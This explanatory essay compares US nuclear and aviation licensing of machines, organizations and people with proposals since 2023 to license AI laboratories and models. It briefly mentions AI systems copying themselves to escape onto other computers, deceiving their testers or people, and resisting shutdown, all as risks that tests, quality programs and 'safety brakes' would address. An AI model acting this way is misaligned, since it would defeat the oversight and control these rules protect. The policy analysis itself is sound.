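# Licensing AI laboratories, models and practitioners: the comparison with nuclear power and aviation

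## How nuclear power and aviation license machines, organizations and people

When a government licenses an activity, it makes the activity illegal for anyone without a license and grants licenses to those who meet set requirements. It can attach conditions to a license and can withdraw it. In the United States, the Nuclear Regulatory Commission (NRC) licenses civilian nuclear reactors, and the Federal Aviation Administration (FAA) licenses civil aviation, where licenses are usually called "certificates". Both agencies license the machine, the organization that builds or runs it, and the people at the controls.

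Since 2023, legislators, AI companies and scholars have proposed applying one or more of these layers of licensing to AI, while others have argued that none of them carries over. *Governing AI R&D* (Mark and Scher, 2025), a study of the legal challenges such rules would face in US courts, uses the term "approval regulation" for the general idea that a company must show through testing and analysis that its product is safe before regulators allow it onto the market. It takes the FAA, the NRC and the Food and Drug Administration as models.

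AI is compared both with nuclear weapons and treaties and with the licensing of nuclear power plants. *The Nuclear Analogy in AI Governance Research* (Hatz, 2025) reviews 43 works that draw lessons for AI from nuclear history and sorts them into four problem areas: the early development of the technology, international strategy, international institutions, and domestic safety regulation. Only domestic safety regulation concerns how a country licenses its own power plants, the comparison at issue in the debate over licensing AI.

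### One scheduled flight

To operate a domestic flight in a twin-engine jet with 180 seats, a US airline itself needs permissions from two agencies. *Certifications, authorizations, and prohibitions* (§ 119.5 in the eCFR, the continuously updated online edition of federal regulations) bars a company from operating as an airline without an air carrier certificate and "operations specifications", the FAA's written authorizations, limits and procedures for that company. The specifications must cover the area where the flight takes place, and the airline may not advertise the flight without the FAA's authorization. The airline also needs economic authority from the Department of Transportation.

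Under the eCFR's *Subpart H—Aircraft Requirements*, an airline may ordinarily fly only an aircraft with US registration and a current airworthiness certificate, and under the eCFR's *§ 91.203 Civil aircraft* that certificate must be on board. It covers only that individual airplane. Before that, the FAA issues a type certificate, its finding that the design meets the airworthiness standards, and usually a production certificate, which permits the factory to build copies of the design. The manufacturer ordinarily holds both. Part 21 of the eCFR's *Title 14, Chapter I* contains the procedures for all three certificates.

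The crew rules in the eCFR require at least two pilots, one of them in command, each with current airman and medical certificates. With 180 seats, the airplane also needs at least four flight attendants: two for the first hundred seats, and one more for each further fifty or part of fifty. On the ground, the airline must have enough qualified dispatchers to keep control of each flight. Pilots, attendants and dispatchers all train in an FAA-approved program. In maintenance, the license requirement applies more to those responsible for the work than to those who physically do it. Whoever is directly in charge of maintenance must hold an airman certificate, and so must each person who carries out a required inspection, with an exception for certificated repair shops abroad. The person in charge need not watch every worker, but must be available to decide questions that workers refer upward.

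### One shift at a power reactor

A shift at a US power reactor depends on fewer kinds of document, because one of them, the company's license to operate that particular plant, covers both the organization and the machine. Under the older route, the company needs a construction permit before it builds and an operating license before it runs the reactor. Lexaris' *10 CFR Part 50*, a listing of the relevant regulations, shows separate provisions for each. The newer route, under Part 52, merges both permissions into a "combined license".

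A reactor vendor can also ask the NRC to certify a standard design before anyone has chosen a site. A power company can then refer to the certified design in its own application. National Law Review's *Navigating Nuclear* (2026) groups design certifications with the approvals that provide "finality on design matters", meaning that applicants do not have to reargue the same design questions for every plant. Certification is optional, and the NRC also accepts applications that do not refer to a certified design.

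The eCFR's *Part 55—Operators' Licenses* requires an operator's license for anyone who manipulates a reactor's controls, and a senior operator's license for anyone who also directs the licensed work of other operators. "Controls" means apparatus whose manipulation directly affects the reactor's power level or its reactivity (roughly, how fast the chain reaction is growing or dying away), so a chemist who samples the cooling water does not need a license under Part 55. Trainees may handle the controls without a license if a licensed operator is present and directing them.

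An operator's license is also much narrower than a driver's license. Under the eCFR's *§ 55.53 Conditions of licenses*, it covers only one facility and the controls named in the license, and the operator cannot transfer it.

A separate rule sets the minimum number of licensed operators and senior operators on shift. According to the NRC's *10 CFR Part 53, Risk-Informed, Technology-Inclusive Regulatory Framework for Commercial Nuclear Plants*, the agency published that rule in 1983, in the aftermath of the accident at Three Mile Island, so that plants would have enough licensed people for emergencies as well as normal operation. Mark and Scher also trace aviation's regulator, the FAA, to an accident, a mid-air collision over the Grand Canyon in 1956.

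The main licenses are below, sorted by layer. "CFR" is the Code of Federal Regulations, in which Title 10 covers energy and Title 14 covers aviation.

| Layer | Nuclear power | Aviation |
|---|---|---|
| Machine | Design certification for a standard design, where the applicant uses one (10 CFR Part 52); construction permit for the individual plant (10 CFR Part 50) | Type certificate for the design, production certificate for the factory's copies, airworthiness certificate for each aircraft (14 CFR Part 21) |
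| Organization | Operating license (10 CFR Part 50) or combined license (10 CFR Part 52), which the operating company holds and which covers the plant as well | Air carrier certificate with operations specifications (14 CFR Part 119); continuing duties over aircraft, crew and maintenance (14 CFR Part 121) |
| Person | Operator and senior operator licenses (10 CFR Part 55) | Pilot and medical certificates (14 CFR Part 61); minimum crew for each airline flight (14 CFR Part 121) |

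The two columns do not match perfectly. An airline holds one certificate for its passenger business, whatever the class or size of its aircraft, so the company is licensed separately from the machine. A reactor license ties one company to one plant, so the division between the machine row and the organization row is somewhat artificial.

Nuclear licensing is also changing. A presidential order of May 2025 told the NRC to make a "wholesale revision" of its regulations. Campbell (2026) reports in *Navigating Nuclear* that the commission affirmed Part 53, a voluntary alternative to the licensing routes in Parts 50 and 52, in March 2026. In October, according to ExecutiveGov's *NRC Finalizes Rule on DOE, DOW Reactor Demonstration Data*, it finalized a rule that lets applicants support a commercial license with test data from federal demonstration reactors if they identify how the commercial plant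 differs. New hearing procedures followed in November. None of these changes removes a layer of licensing, though Part 53 reduces the requirements in one.

### How the layers back each other up

No license in the table is enough by itself. The owner of an approved airplane may not sell seats on it without an air carrier certificate. A certificated airline may not put an unairworthy airplane into service. Even when the airline is certificated and the airplane is airworthy, the flight is illegal if either pilot lacks a current medical certificate.

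The layers also refer to each other. The airplane's airworthiness certificate or approved flight manual sets a minimum crew, and an airline may not fly with fewer. Outside the airlines, the eCFR's *§ 91.5 Pilot in command of aircraft requiring more than one* sets conditions for the pilot in command of any aircraft whose type certificate calls for more than one pilot. Airlines also have to demonstrate that they can evacuate a full cabin. If an airline used five flight attendants in that demonstration on the 180-seat jet, it may not afterwards take off in the fullest seating layout with four, even though four would satisfy the ordinary formula.

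Some tests cover two layers together. Before an airline uses a type of airplane in a given kind of operation, it must normally fly at least 50 hours of proving tests, including a representative number of flights into en route airports, and it may not carry passengers during these tests. The airplane's design already has its type certificate by then, but the FAA still needs evidence that the airline can operate the airplane in that kind of service.

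A US airline may lease a foreign-registered airplane without a crew and fly it without a US airworthiness certificate, but other requirements still apply. The design must have a US type certificate. The airplane must carry an airworthiness certificate from the country where it is registered and meet the US requirements that would apply if it were registered in the United States. The crew must be US-certificated airmen employed by the airline.

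Nuclear rules tie the person to the organization even more tightly. Nobody can apply for an operator's license alone, because the application must include a written request from the company that will employ the applicant and evidence that the company needs an operator. If a licensed operator later develops a permanent condition and no longer meets the medical standard, the company must notify the NRC within 30 days of learning of the diagnosis.

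Part 53 shows that regulators can license operators less strictly when there is a stronger safety case for the machine. Under the eCFR's *§ 53.810 Generally licensed reactor operators*, anyone employed in a suitable position at a "self-reliant-mitigation facility" holds a license automatically, without an individual application. As the name suggests, these plants are designed to limit the consequences of an accident without relying on operators to step in. The operators must still follow the procedures and conditions in the plant's own license, so some of the responsibility for their conduct shifts to the organization.

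Licensing machines, organizations and people separately also gives the regulator sanctions of different sizes. Withdrawing a pilot's certificate removes one person from the cockpit, withdrawing an airworthiness certificate grounds one airplane, and withdrawing an air carrier certificate stops every flight the company runs. A regulator that issued only one kind of license would have fewer options between doing nothing and shutting everything down.

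### A license is not registration, disclosure or audit

Much of the argument over AI is about duties that resemble a license but are weaker. Registration requires you to tell the government who you are and what you do, but not to get its permission. Disclosure requires you to report or publish information, such as test results or accidents. In an audit, someone other than the people doing the work checks their conduct or records against a standard.

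Aviation uses registration, disclosure and audits alongside its licenses, which makes the differences fairly easy to see. One paragraph of the rules requires an airline's jet to have both a registration and an airworthiness certificate. The registration records which aircraft it is and who owns it, while the certificate records a judgment that it is fit to fly. An airline that leases a foreign airplane must disclose the lease by filing a copy with the FAA. It must also open its maintenance records to the FAA and to the National Transportation Safety Board, the federal accident investigator, which makes an audit possible.

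Licensing, registration, disclosure and auditing differ in whether a company must wait for the government before it acts. A company that needs a license has to wait for a reply to its application, while one that only has to register or disclose can go ahead once it has filed its papers. An audit can run while the activity continues, and a bad finding stops the activity only if another rule gives it that effect.

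A "registration" that an agency could refuse on the merits would work as a license, whatever its official name. The automatic permission for operators under Part 53 is a borderline case. No official examines the individual, but the permission covers only people who observe its restrictions, so it is still a license. Licensing can also be flexible. The NRC can grant an operator a conditional license that accommodates a medical problem, and it can exempt people from parts of the operator rules if the exemption is lawful, endangers nobody and serves the public interest.

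In both industries, the weaker duties to report and allow inspections mostly support the stronger duty to hold a license, because they give the regulator grounds for changing or withdrawing it. Without a license requirement, reports and inspections can still inform the public or a court, but the regulator has no license to withdraw.

### The AI terms

A frontier model is a general-purpose AI model at or near the highest capability available at the time. A laboratory is a company that trains such models; most bills call it a "developer". In training, large numbers of computers repeatedly adjust the model's internal numbers until it does well on the material and tasks its makers have chosen. These numbers, called weights, make up the model and can be copied as a file. Anyone with the file and suitable hardware can run the model without the laboratory's help.

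Almost everyone who uses a model uses it through a deployed system, which combines the weights with instructions, tools, filters and monitoring. The same weights can run both in a chat window that only answers questions and in a program that edits files and sends email. Mark and Scher likewise treat the weights, the training algorithms, the algorithms that run the finished model and the surrounding "scaffolding" as separate parts that a regulation could affect. An agent is a deployed system that works through a task in many steps, using tools and reacting to the results, with little human direction between steps.

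Internal use means that a laboratory runs a model for its own work or tests before any public release. Release means making the model available to outsiders, often through an application or an API, which lets other companies' software send requests to a model on computers the laboratory controls. With either, the laboratory keeps the weights and can change the filters or cut off access. In an open-weight release, the laboratory publishes the weights, so others can run and modify the model, and the laboratory cannot recall the copies.

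Mark and Scher concentrate on three points at which a government could require permission: training, the release of weights, and API access. Under that scheme, a laboratory with permission to train a model would need no further permission to use it internally.

### The cells to fill for AI

Applied to AI, the table would list a model as the machine, a laboratory as the organization and some set of individuals as the people. Each entry would need to be defined. The "machine" could be the weights or a deployed system, and it is not obvious who counts as the operator of an agent that acts largely unattended.

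There are four positions on which of those cells to fill for AI. Some people would license the laboratory, requiring a company to show that it is fit to build and run frontier models before it does so, as an airline must before it sells seats. Others would have a regulator or its delegate approve each model before release. A third group would give named individuals a personal license that they could lose. Opponents of licensing would require none of these and rely instead on weaker duties, such as disclosure and audit, or on ordinary liability law.

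## The 2023 calls for a federal AI licensing agency

In May 2023 Sam Altman, the chief executive of OpenAI, told a US Senate subcommittee that he favored creating a federal agency to license the most capable AI models. Microsoft, OpenAI's partner, published a licensing plan nine days later. In September the subcommittee's chair, the Democrat Richard Blumenthal, and its senior Republican, Josh Hawley, put licensing first in their framework for an AI law. All three proposals involve a licensing agency, but it is often unclear whether the agency would license companies or models.

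### Altman's testimony of 16 May 2023

*Transcript* (Hendrix, 2023) is a rush record of the hearing. Altman appeared with Christina Montgomery, IBM's chief privacy and trust officer, and Gary Marcus, an emeritus professor at New York University and a well-known critic of current AI methods. In his opening statement, Altman suggested that the government combine licensing and testing requirements for the development and release of models above a capability threshold. He was more specific when Senator John Kennedy asked each witness for two or three concrete reforms.

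Altman proposed a new agency that would license "any effort above a certain scale of capabilities", with the power to revoke licenses and enforce safety standards. The standards would focus on dangerous capabilities, and a model would have to pass specific tests before a company deployed it, such as a test of whether it can copy itself and escape onto other computers. He would also require audits by experts who worked for neither the company nor the agency, to check whether a model met the stated thresholds, including percentage scores on particular questions.

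An "effort" sounds like a company or one of its projects, but the tests and audits all apply to models, and no senator asked Altman which he meant to license. He may have meant that each new model needs its own license, as each airliner design needs its own type certificate, or that a laboratory keeps one license as long as its models pass, which is closer to how an airline holds its air carrier certificate.

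The senators compared AI to nuclear power, but the comparison did not settle whether to license OpenAI or GPT-4, the company's most capable model at the time, because a reactor license covers a company and its plant together. Lindsey Graham pointed out that nobody can build a nuclear power plant without a license from the NRC. He asked whether AI tools should need a license too, and Altman replied that OpenAI had been calling for this. Peter Welch repeated the comparison near the end of the hearing, and Altman called it a great analogy.

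Altman also named different stages at which the rules would apply. He spoke to Kennedy of tests before deployment. When Hawley asked about a six-month pause in development, he answered that what mattered was audits, safety standards and red teaming (deliberate attempts to make a system fail), and he mentioned standards that a model must pass before training. Nobody can test a model before it is trained, so he presumably meant a review of the laboratory's plans or of its previous model, but he did not explain.

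Altman told Senator Jon Ossoff that the easiest way to decide which models the licensing rules should cover would be a compute threshold, a set number of arithmetic operations used in training. The number would have to change as algorithms became more efficient. He preferred a threshold based on capabilities and suggested two, helping to create novel biological agents and persuading or manipulating people. He wanted lighter rules for startups, open-source projects and independent researchers.

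He told Senator Mazie Hirono, though, that the licensing scheme was for systems approaching artificial general intelligence, roughly AI that can match people at most intellectual work, and not for what models could do in 2023. He said such systems might take a long time to arrive. This is hard to reconcile with his persuasion threshold, because a literal reading of "a model that can persuade" might have covered models already on sale. Marcus had earlier told the senators about a paper, not yet peer-reviewed, in which opinionated language models changed their users' views.

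Marcus leaned toward requiring approval for products, with a safety review like the Food and Drug Administration's before a company offered a system to roughly 100 million people. To get a license, the company would submit a safety case, a structured argument with evidence that the system is safe enough for its stated use. Outside scientists would review the case. An agency would monitor the product after release and could recall it.

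Montgomery wanted Congress to regulate particular uses of AI rather than the technology itself. She did not think a new agency was necessary, although she said some tools might "potentially" need a license. Later, when Senator Cory Booker asked if she could imagine a need for a specialized agency, she said she could.

### Microsoft's separate licenses for models and data centers

Microsoft's *Governing AI* (2023) endorsed Altman's call and the creation of a new regulator. It proposed new licenses for "highly capable" models and for the data centers that run them. For applications, such as a bank's use of AI to decide on mortgages, Microsoft thought existing law would mostly be enough if agencies and courts learned to apply it.

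A company would need a license to develop or deploy a highly capable model. Microsoft expected the conditions to include:

- advance notice to the regulator of large training runs
- risk assessments that look for dangerous or unexpected capabilities
- extensive testing before release by people inside and outside the company
- monitoring after release

The regulator would permit particular uses based on the risk and how well users and others could manage it. Microsoft's plan is more detailed than Altman's and covers training as well as release, but Microsoft did not say how a regulator should decide whether a model had passed.

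The data center license would go to whoever operates the computers. Applicants would have to meet requirements for cybersecurity, physical security and safety architecture, and perhaps for compliance with export controls. Licensed operators would share information about threats with model developers and the regulator. For sensitive uses, they would also check who their customers were, much as banks must to prevent money laundering. Microsoft suggested that operators might report any use of computing power that looked like a large training run.

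Of the permissions in the previous section, a reactor license is the most similar to the data center license, because it also ties an operator to a physical site. A developer could deploy a licensed model only in a licensed data center, and the data center's checks would help the regulator find unlicensed developers. Microsoft thought enforcement would require licensing data centers. Anyone with access to a model's weights can easily move them across borders, but training and running such a model takes specialized chips and a lot of computing power.

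Microsoft had a commercial interest in this proposal, since it had built the supercomputer in Iowa on which OpenAI developed its GPT models. A rule requiring all frontier work to take place in licensed data centers would suit a company well placed to get a license. The blueprint partly addresses this concern by letting developers build and license their own facilities, though few could afford to.

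Microsoft, like Altman, had trouble defining the threshold. It called training compute a workable but imperfect measure that better algorithms would soon undermine. It proposed starting with compute and moving to a capability threshold "in short order". On the day the blueprint came out, Microsoft's president, Brad Smith, said the new agency would need to define the class of powerful models itself, according to GeekWire's *How can humanity reap AI's rewards and minimize its risks?*.

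Microsoft added one requirement based on a system's use rather than its capability. AI systems that control critical infrastructure, such as an electricity grid or a city's water supply, would have to run in licensed data centers and have "safety brakes" that let people disengage or shut down the system. An office assistant at a power company would not need them.

### The Blumenthal–Hawley framework, clause by clause

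The short framework that Senator Blumenthal's office published in September has five sentences on licensing, and most of the difficulty is in the first two.

The heading calls for a licensing regime under an independent oversight body, but the first sentence would require companies to register with that body. This applies to companies that develop "sophisticated general-purpose A.I. models", such as GPT-4, or models used in high-risk situations, such as facial recognition. Under the licensing requirements in the second sentence, a company would have to register information about its models and maintain programs for risk management, pre-deployment testing, data governance and adverse incident reporting.

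The senators evidently meant something stronger than registration. In a client alert, the law firm Crowell & Moring understood them to mean that companies must both register and pursue a license. But the text does not require a company without a license to stop work, and it gives no grounds for refusing a license and no procedure for withdrawing one.

The oversight body could audit "companies seeking licenses". Read literally, this leaves out companies that already have a license, though that may be a drafting accident. The body would also cooperate with other enforcers, and the senators wanted Congress to consider letting state attorneys general enforce the rules alongside it. It would report on technical developments and AI's economic effects, including effects on jobs. Its staff would face strict conflict-of-interest rules, to make it harder for the industry to capture the agency.

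The license would go to a company, but its conditions are largely about models. The company must provide information about them, test them before anyone uses them, and report any harm they cause. The framework requires a testing program but sets no score that a model must reach, whereas Altman had asked for tests that a model must pass. A laboratory could therefore run a thorough program, get a worrying result and release the model anyway, unless the oversight body treated the release as a failure of risk management.

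The licensing section does not cover individual practitioners, so the engineers who train a model, the manager who approves its release and the people who operate it would not need personal licenses. The framework gives consumers a right to human review of decisions made with AI, but it sets no qualifications for the reviewer.

The two triggers cover different kinds of company. Whether a model is "sophisticated general-purpose" depends on what it can do, though the senators gave no number or test for this. The "high-risk situations" trigger depends instead on where someone uses the model. A small firm with a simple face-recognition product would have to register, even though its model would fall well below Altman's threshold. The duty also falls on the developer, who may not control where customers use the model. In effect, the senators combined Altman's approach with something like Montgomery's,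 and required both kinds of company to maintain the same four programs.

The rest of the framework does not depend on a license. Developers would disclose information about training data, accuracy and safety, and the oversight body would run a public database of models and incidents. Companies that use AI in consequential decisions would have to tell people about the AI and let them ask for human review. The framework calls these measures "safety brakes", a term Microsoft's blueprint uses for a shutdown mechanism. People harmed by AI could sue, and Congress would clarify that Section 230, the law that protects online platforms from liability for what their users post, does not cover AI.

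### Support and doubts in 2023

Hawley had wanted lawsuits from the start. At the May hearing he objected that companies usually end up controlling the agencies meant to oversee them, and proposed that Congress "just let people sue you". Marcus replied that litigation can take a decade and that existing law has gaps. The framework contains both a licensing body and a right to sue, so the two senators seem to have settled the disagreement by including both. Blumenthal's own worry in May was that Congress could create ten new agencies and the companies would still outmaneuver them if they lacked money and scientific expertise.

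The subcommittee held a hearing on the framework on 12 September. According to Crowell & Moring's *Oversight of AI* (2023), Smith called the framework a "strong and positive" step and welcomed its distinction between companies that develop AI and those that deploy it. In his written statement, Microsoft's *Developing and deploying AI responsibly*, he also asked the senators to give more attention to AI's opportunities, especially in government services.

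Woodrow Hartzog, a law professor at Boston University, thought rules like the framework's were too weak. He described audits, assessments and certifications as half-measures that let lawmakers believe they have done enough, and he wanted Congress to ask first whether some AI systems should exist. This is a fair objection to a license that depends on maintaining programs, because a company can meet every procedural condition and still build a system that shouldn't exist.

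William Dally, the chief scientist of the chip maker NVIDIA, agreed that companies should not release models before they are safe, but dismissed uncontrollable general AI as science fiction. He also said that no country or company controls a "chokepoint" for AI. If he was right, a US license would have limited reach. Altman had been more hopeful in May, suggesting that the United States could use its power over the chip supply chain to help set standards that other countries would have to follow.

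The Center for AI Policy, a group that campaigned for AI safety legislation, supported the licensing proposal but wanted more detail. Its *Strengths of Hawley and Blumenthal's Framework* (2023) asks for the legislation to include specific criteria for which systems need a license, and thresholds that account for more efficient algorithms. It also proposes a fast-track exemption for models that plainly pose no catastrophic risk, such as those for fraud detection. Licensing officials would examine a developer's technical safeguards, its information security, and its tests for abilities such as designing bioweapons or deceiving people.

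The same group argued for strict liability, meaning liability without proof of negligence, when an AI system causes more than $100 million in damage. It reasoned that any sufficiently specific standard of care might be obsolete within a few years. That is a good argument for strict liability, but it also counts against a license with detailed technical conditions, unless the agency can rewrite them quickly.

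CSET, the Center for Security and Emerging Technology at Georgetown University, raised a more basic difficulty. It argued that before the government could properly license firms, someone had to define the key elements of safety, responsibility and harm that the firms were supposed to deal with. CSET offered its work on a database of AI incidents as a starting point. A record of past harms would help, but it would provide little information about capabilities that no model has had before, which were Altman's main concern. CSET did not settle on what to license either. It wrote of licensing firms, but in the same passage quoted its executive director's suggestion to Congress that a new agency might "license AI software".

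### What became of the proposals

Congress did not create the agency. Inside Privacy reported in 2023 that Blumenthal hoped to have a detailed legislative proposal ready by the end of the year. AGORA, a database of AI policy documents, lists the *Bipartisan Framework for U.S. AI Act* (2023) as proposed but not enacted, in an entry whose text was collected in September 2024.

In September 2025 Hawley and Blumenthal introduced a bill that would bar companies from deploying an advanced model until it met set safety criteria (Nextgov, *Senators propose federal approval framework for advanced AI systems going to market*, 2025). The senators had previously proposed licensing companies that maintain testing programs, but the new bill would require approval of each advanced model. A bipartisan House group took a different approach in a discussion draft of June 2026. *US Federal* (Samp, Tobey and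 colleagues, 2026) lists reporting duties and mandatory third-party audits among the draft's main requirements for frontier developers.

Altman moved the other way and, testifying to the Senate again in May 2025, opposed requiring companies to get government approval before releasing a model. He could point out that his licensing scheme had always been meant for systems more powerful than those of 2023. But he had also told Kennedy that a model should have to pass specific tests before deployment, under an agency that could revoke the developer's license. That seems little different from the approval he later opposed.

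## The case for licensing the laboratory

The 2023 proposals left it unclear whether the license would apply to the company or the model. There is a good case for licensing the company. Much of the danger from frontier AI depends on how a laboratory works, including who can copy the weights, who can approve a training run, and what the staff do when a test goes badly. A laboratory's organization also changes more slowly than its models do. Airlines and nuclear operators already hold licenses that depend on how they run themselves, and the rules for those licenses are detailed enough to borrow from.

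### Why the company and not the model

Ball and Ramakrishnan (2025), in *Entity-Based Regulation in Frontier AI Governance*, argue that frontier AI law should cover large developers, such as companies that spend more than $1 billion a year on AI research and development, rather than particular models or uses. The duties they consider range from disclosure to oversight like that of a nuclear plant, with operating licenses and continuous inspection, but they take no position on how far the law should go. Their argument is therefore about who should hold a license if there is one, not whether to require one.

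Part of the case for licensing the laboratory is that it is hard to define what counts as a new model. Laboratories make new systems by adjusting old ones, combining them and giving them tools. A rule that required a filing for every new model would cover trivial changes or miss important ones, depending on how legislators defined the term. A rule for companies would work without that definition. A company would regularly report any dangerous capabilities it had found. It would also disclose any major decision likely to increase capabilities greatly, whether it called this a new model, a new system or a new training method.

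Measurable properties of a model don't solve the problem either. SB 1047, a California bill that the governor vetoed in September 2024, would have covered models trained with more than 10^26 operations. The same month, OpenAI released o1, which did better on many tasks the longer it worked on them, and o1-mini, a smaller version that beat many frontier models at coding and mathematics. Ball and Ramakrishnan think o1-mini almost certainly fell below the bill's threshold. They add that a law triggered instead by dangerous properties would give laboratories a reason not to look for them.

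Other dangers come from the laboratory as a whole rather than from any one model. A laboratory might guard a powerful training method so badly that a foreign government steals it, hire someone who sabotages its safety systems, or quietly abolish the committee responsible for preventing both. Two models can also be more dangerous together than apart. Ball and Ramakrishnan imagine a highly capable agent with no knowledge of how to make biological weapons, and a much weaker model at the same company that has some of that knowledge. Rules applied to each model separately would not address the danger of combining them.

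Ball and Ramakrishnan compare laboratories to banks. A safe financial product can become risky overnight if something goes wrong inside the bank, whereas a drug that has left the factory rarely becomes riskier because of what its maker does next. US law often regulates financial firms as firms, but it approves drugs one at a time. An AI system with hundreds of millions of users is more like the financial product, because people keep finding new ways to trick it and the laboratory has to keep responding. They conclude that there is "no such thing as a safe model per se". This is a persuasive reason to watch the laboratory, but a less persuasive one to stop examining the model. An airplane also becomes dangerous if its airline neglects it, and the FAA certifies both airplanes and airlines.

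Ball and Ramakrishnan consider two objections. The first is that a company might split itself into subsidiaries to stay below the spending threshold. They reply that courts and regulators already know how to treat related companies as one, and that with so few frontier laboratories an attempt would be obvious. The second, more serious objection is that if dangerous capabilities spread to models well behind the frontier, a law that covers only the largest laboratories will miss most of the companies it should cover. They admit they have no very good answer to this, although they think the frontier laboratories would still need their own rules.

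### What an airline has to show

*Management personnel required for operations conducted under part 121 of this chapter* (eCFR § 119.65) requires an airline to have enough qualified managers and technical staff to ensure "the highest degree of safety" in its operations. The airline must have a full-time director of safety, director of operations, director of maintenance and chief inspector, and a full-time chief pilot for each category of aircraft it uses, or people in equivalent posts.

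An airline chooses the managers it is required to have, but the FAA checks their qualifications. The FAA's *Required Management Personnel Qualification Summary Forms and Quality Audit Forms* require résumés and details of each manager's certificates and experience, which officials compare with the minimum requirements. Under the Code of Federal Regulations, the airline must also set out each manager's duties and authority in its manual, list their names and business addresses, and tell the FAA within 10 days if a manager is replaced or a post becomes vacant. The rule applies to the airline as the certificate holder, though some people would go further at AI laboratories and license such managers individually.

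According to the aviation software vendor Aviatize, an airline's operations specifications have five parts, covering general matters, en route authorizations, aircraft, training, and everything else. An airline that wants to add an aircraft type, an international route or a training program outside its existing specifications must get them amended first. Under a similar rule, an AI laboratory with permission to offer a chat assistant would need an amendment before it let agents work unattended in customers' networks or used a model to help train the next one. The regulator would not need to decide whether either change produced a "new model".

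A laboratory could run the equivalent of an airline's proving flights with a small group of users. The regulator would check whether the monitoring staff noticed a planted failure and how long they took to shut the system down.

*14 CFR Part 119* also covers safety management systems, and Part 5 contains the detailed requirements. A safety management system is a company-wide process for finding hazards and reducing them before they cause an accident. It has four components. The safety policy sets objectives and names an executive accountable for the whole system. Safety risk management requires the airline to look for hazards when it introduces a new system or changes a procedure, and to control the risks it finds. Under safety assurance, the airline checks whether those controls work, partly through confidential reports from employees. Safety promotion covers training and communication.

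### What a nuclear quality assurance program contains

The Code of Federal Regulations' *Appendix B to Part 50* dates from 1970 and sets out 18 quality assurance criteria. It defines quality assurance as the planned and systematic actions needed for "adequate confidence" that a structure, system or component will perform satisfactorily in service. The criteria cover every activity that affects safety-related equipment, from design and purchasing to refueling and repairs. Carrying out a quality assurance program is a condition of every power reactor's operating license (Code of Federal Regulations, 2016), so a company that neglects the program violates its license even if nothing has gone wrong at the plant.

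The first criterion requires that quality staff have enough authority and freedom to identify problems, recommend solutions and verify that someone has carried them out. They must also report to a level of management that gives them sufficient independence from cost and schedule when these conflict with safety. A company can hire contractors to run the program, but it remains responsible for it. At an AI laboratory, the independence requirement would bar the head of safety testing from reporting to the executive whose launch date depends on the result.

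Design control begins with the plant's design bases, the functions and limits that the design has to meet. The company must have a way to ensure that drawings, specifications and procedures reflect them correctly. Someone other than the original designer has to verify the design, though that person may work for the same organization. If the company relies on a test program to verify a particular feature, it must test a prototype under the most adverse design conditions. Later changes, including those made on site, need controls as strict as those for the original design. For a laboratory, adjusting a model's instructions just before launch would be such a change.

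The company must also control its suppliers. Its purchase documents must include the relevant safety requirements and, where necessary, require contractors to run their own quality programs. The company evaluates suppliers, inspects their work at the source where appropriate, and examines what they deliver. It must have evidence at the plant that a part meets its requirements before anyone installs or uses it. A frontier laboratory buys training data, computing services and practice environments for its agents, and a flaw in any of these can end up in the model.

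When staff find a faulty part, they must identify it, keep it from accidental use and decide by a documented procedure whether to accept, reject, repair or rework it. If the problem is significant, the company must also find the cause, act to prevent a repetition, and report both to management. Similarly, a laboratory that found a model deceiving its testers would have to find out why, and could not simply train the behavior away.

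Finally, the company must audit the whole program on a planned schedule. Trained people with no direct responsibility for an area check whether its staff comply with the program and whether the program works. Management reviews the results, and auditors return to deficient areas where necessary. The company runs these audits in addition to any NRC inspection.

### What the law already asks of laboratories

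*Frontier AI Regulation*, a paper by Markus Anderljung and colleagues from July 2023, two months after Altman's testimony, considered requiring a license to develop frontier models. A company would need the government's permission before training such a model, as well as any permission it needed to release it. The paper presented licensing as one way to enforce safety standards, alongside letting a supervisory authority penalize companies.

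Legislators have since adopted the idea that duties should fall on the company, but have not required it to hold a licence. California's SB 53, which became law in 2025, requires large frontier developers to publish and follow a framework for managing catastrophic risks, including those from internal use. They must also report serious safety incidents to the state and protect employees who raise concerns. *Trust but Verify* (2026), a Carnegie Endowment report by Scott Singer, Marta Ziosi and others, describes the approach as trusting companies to design their own risk management while giving government bodies the power to check their claims. It credits SB 53 with inspiring similar frameworks in New York and in Illinois's SB 315.

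The Center for Strategic and International Studies (CSIS), a Washington think tank, found four duties that recur across state and foreign laws, including a safety framework. Its *Toward a Federal Framework* reports that modest bills mirroring what companies already do became law, while the most ambitious bills failed. The companies that would need an organization license are therefore already familiar with much of what it would involve. But no laboratory needs California's permission to train or release a model, and if a company breaks its own framework, the state's remedy is a financial penalty.

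The FRONTIER Act, a House bill of July 2026, would license the organizations that assess AI laboratories, not the laboratories themselves. According to *FRONTIER Act Section by Section* (2026), from Rep. Trahan's office, a federal under secretary would license independent verification organizations, and each "very large" developer would have to retain one. The verifier would assess whether the developer's framework, governance, monitoring and mitigations reduce catastrophic risk to an acceptable level. *Congress moves at tech pace*, a post on the forum LessWrong, describes the bill as "still a visibility bill at heart", with stronger enforcement than its predecessor.

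### Turning the requirements into laboratory rules

Laboratories already have some of the policies and procedures that licensing would need. *Common Elements of Frontier AI Safety Policies*, from METR, a nonprofit that evaluates AI models, compares the policies of 12 companies. Their shared elements include thresholds for dangerous capabilities and measures to keep unauthorized people from accessing model weights. A template policy from METR also covers who is responsible for which risks, adequate resources, incident reporting and protection from retaliation. OpenAI's September 2026 guidelines for frontier training runs list approvals, accountability, pausing, escalation, audits and the ability to roll back a change, according to IT-Online's *Tech giants raise the AI safety bar* (2026).

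Security is the most developed area. RAND's *Achieving AI Model Weight Security Level 3 (SL3)* (2026) proposes 262 controls to protect weights against organized criminals and insiders, and its researchers think a laboratory could put them in place within six to 12 months. Testing is much less developed. The Institute for Security and Technology (2026), commenting on plans for a federal framework, warns that severe-risk evaluations and outside audits depend on methods that do not yet exist, and that there is no established body of certified assessors to carry them out.

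The table below compares the airline and nuclear requirements with what a laboratory would need. The last column gives the closest match in late 2026, or "none" where laboratories had no agreed standard or practice to adopt.

| Requirement | Laboratory counterpart | Closest match in late 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| Named, qualified managers (airline) | Named heads of safety, security, training and release, whose experience a regulator checks | Company policies assign responsibility; no regulator checks qualifications |
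| Operations specifications (airline) | A list of permitted kinds of training, internal use and release, amended before the laboratory adds another | None |
| Proving flights (airline) | A trial of monitoring and shutdown in front of the regulator | None |
| Safety management system (airline) | A process for finding and reducing hazards, with protected reports from staff | Frameworks and employee protections under state law |
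| Independent quality staff (nuclear) | Safety staff outside the research and product teams who can stop a run | Voluntary guidelines on pausing and escalation |
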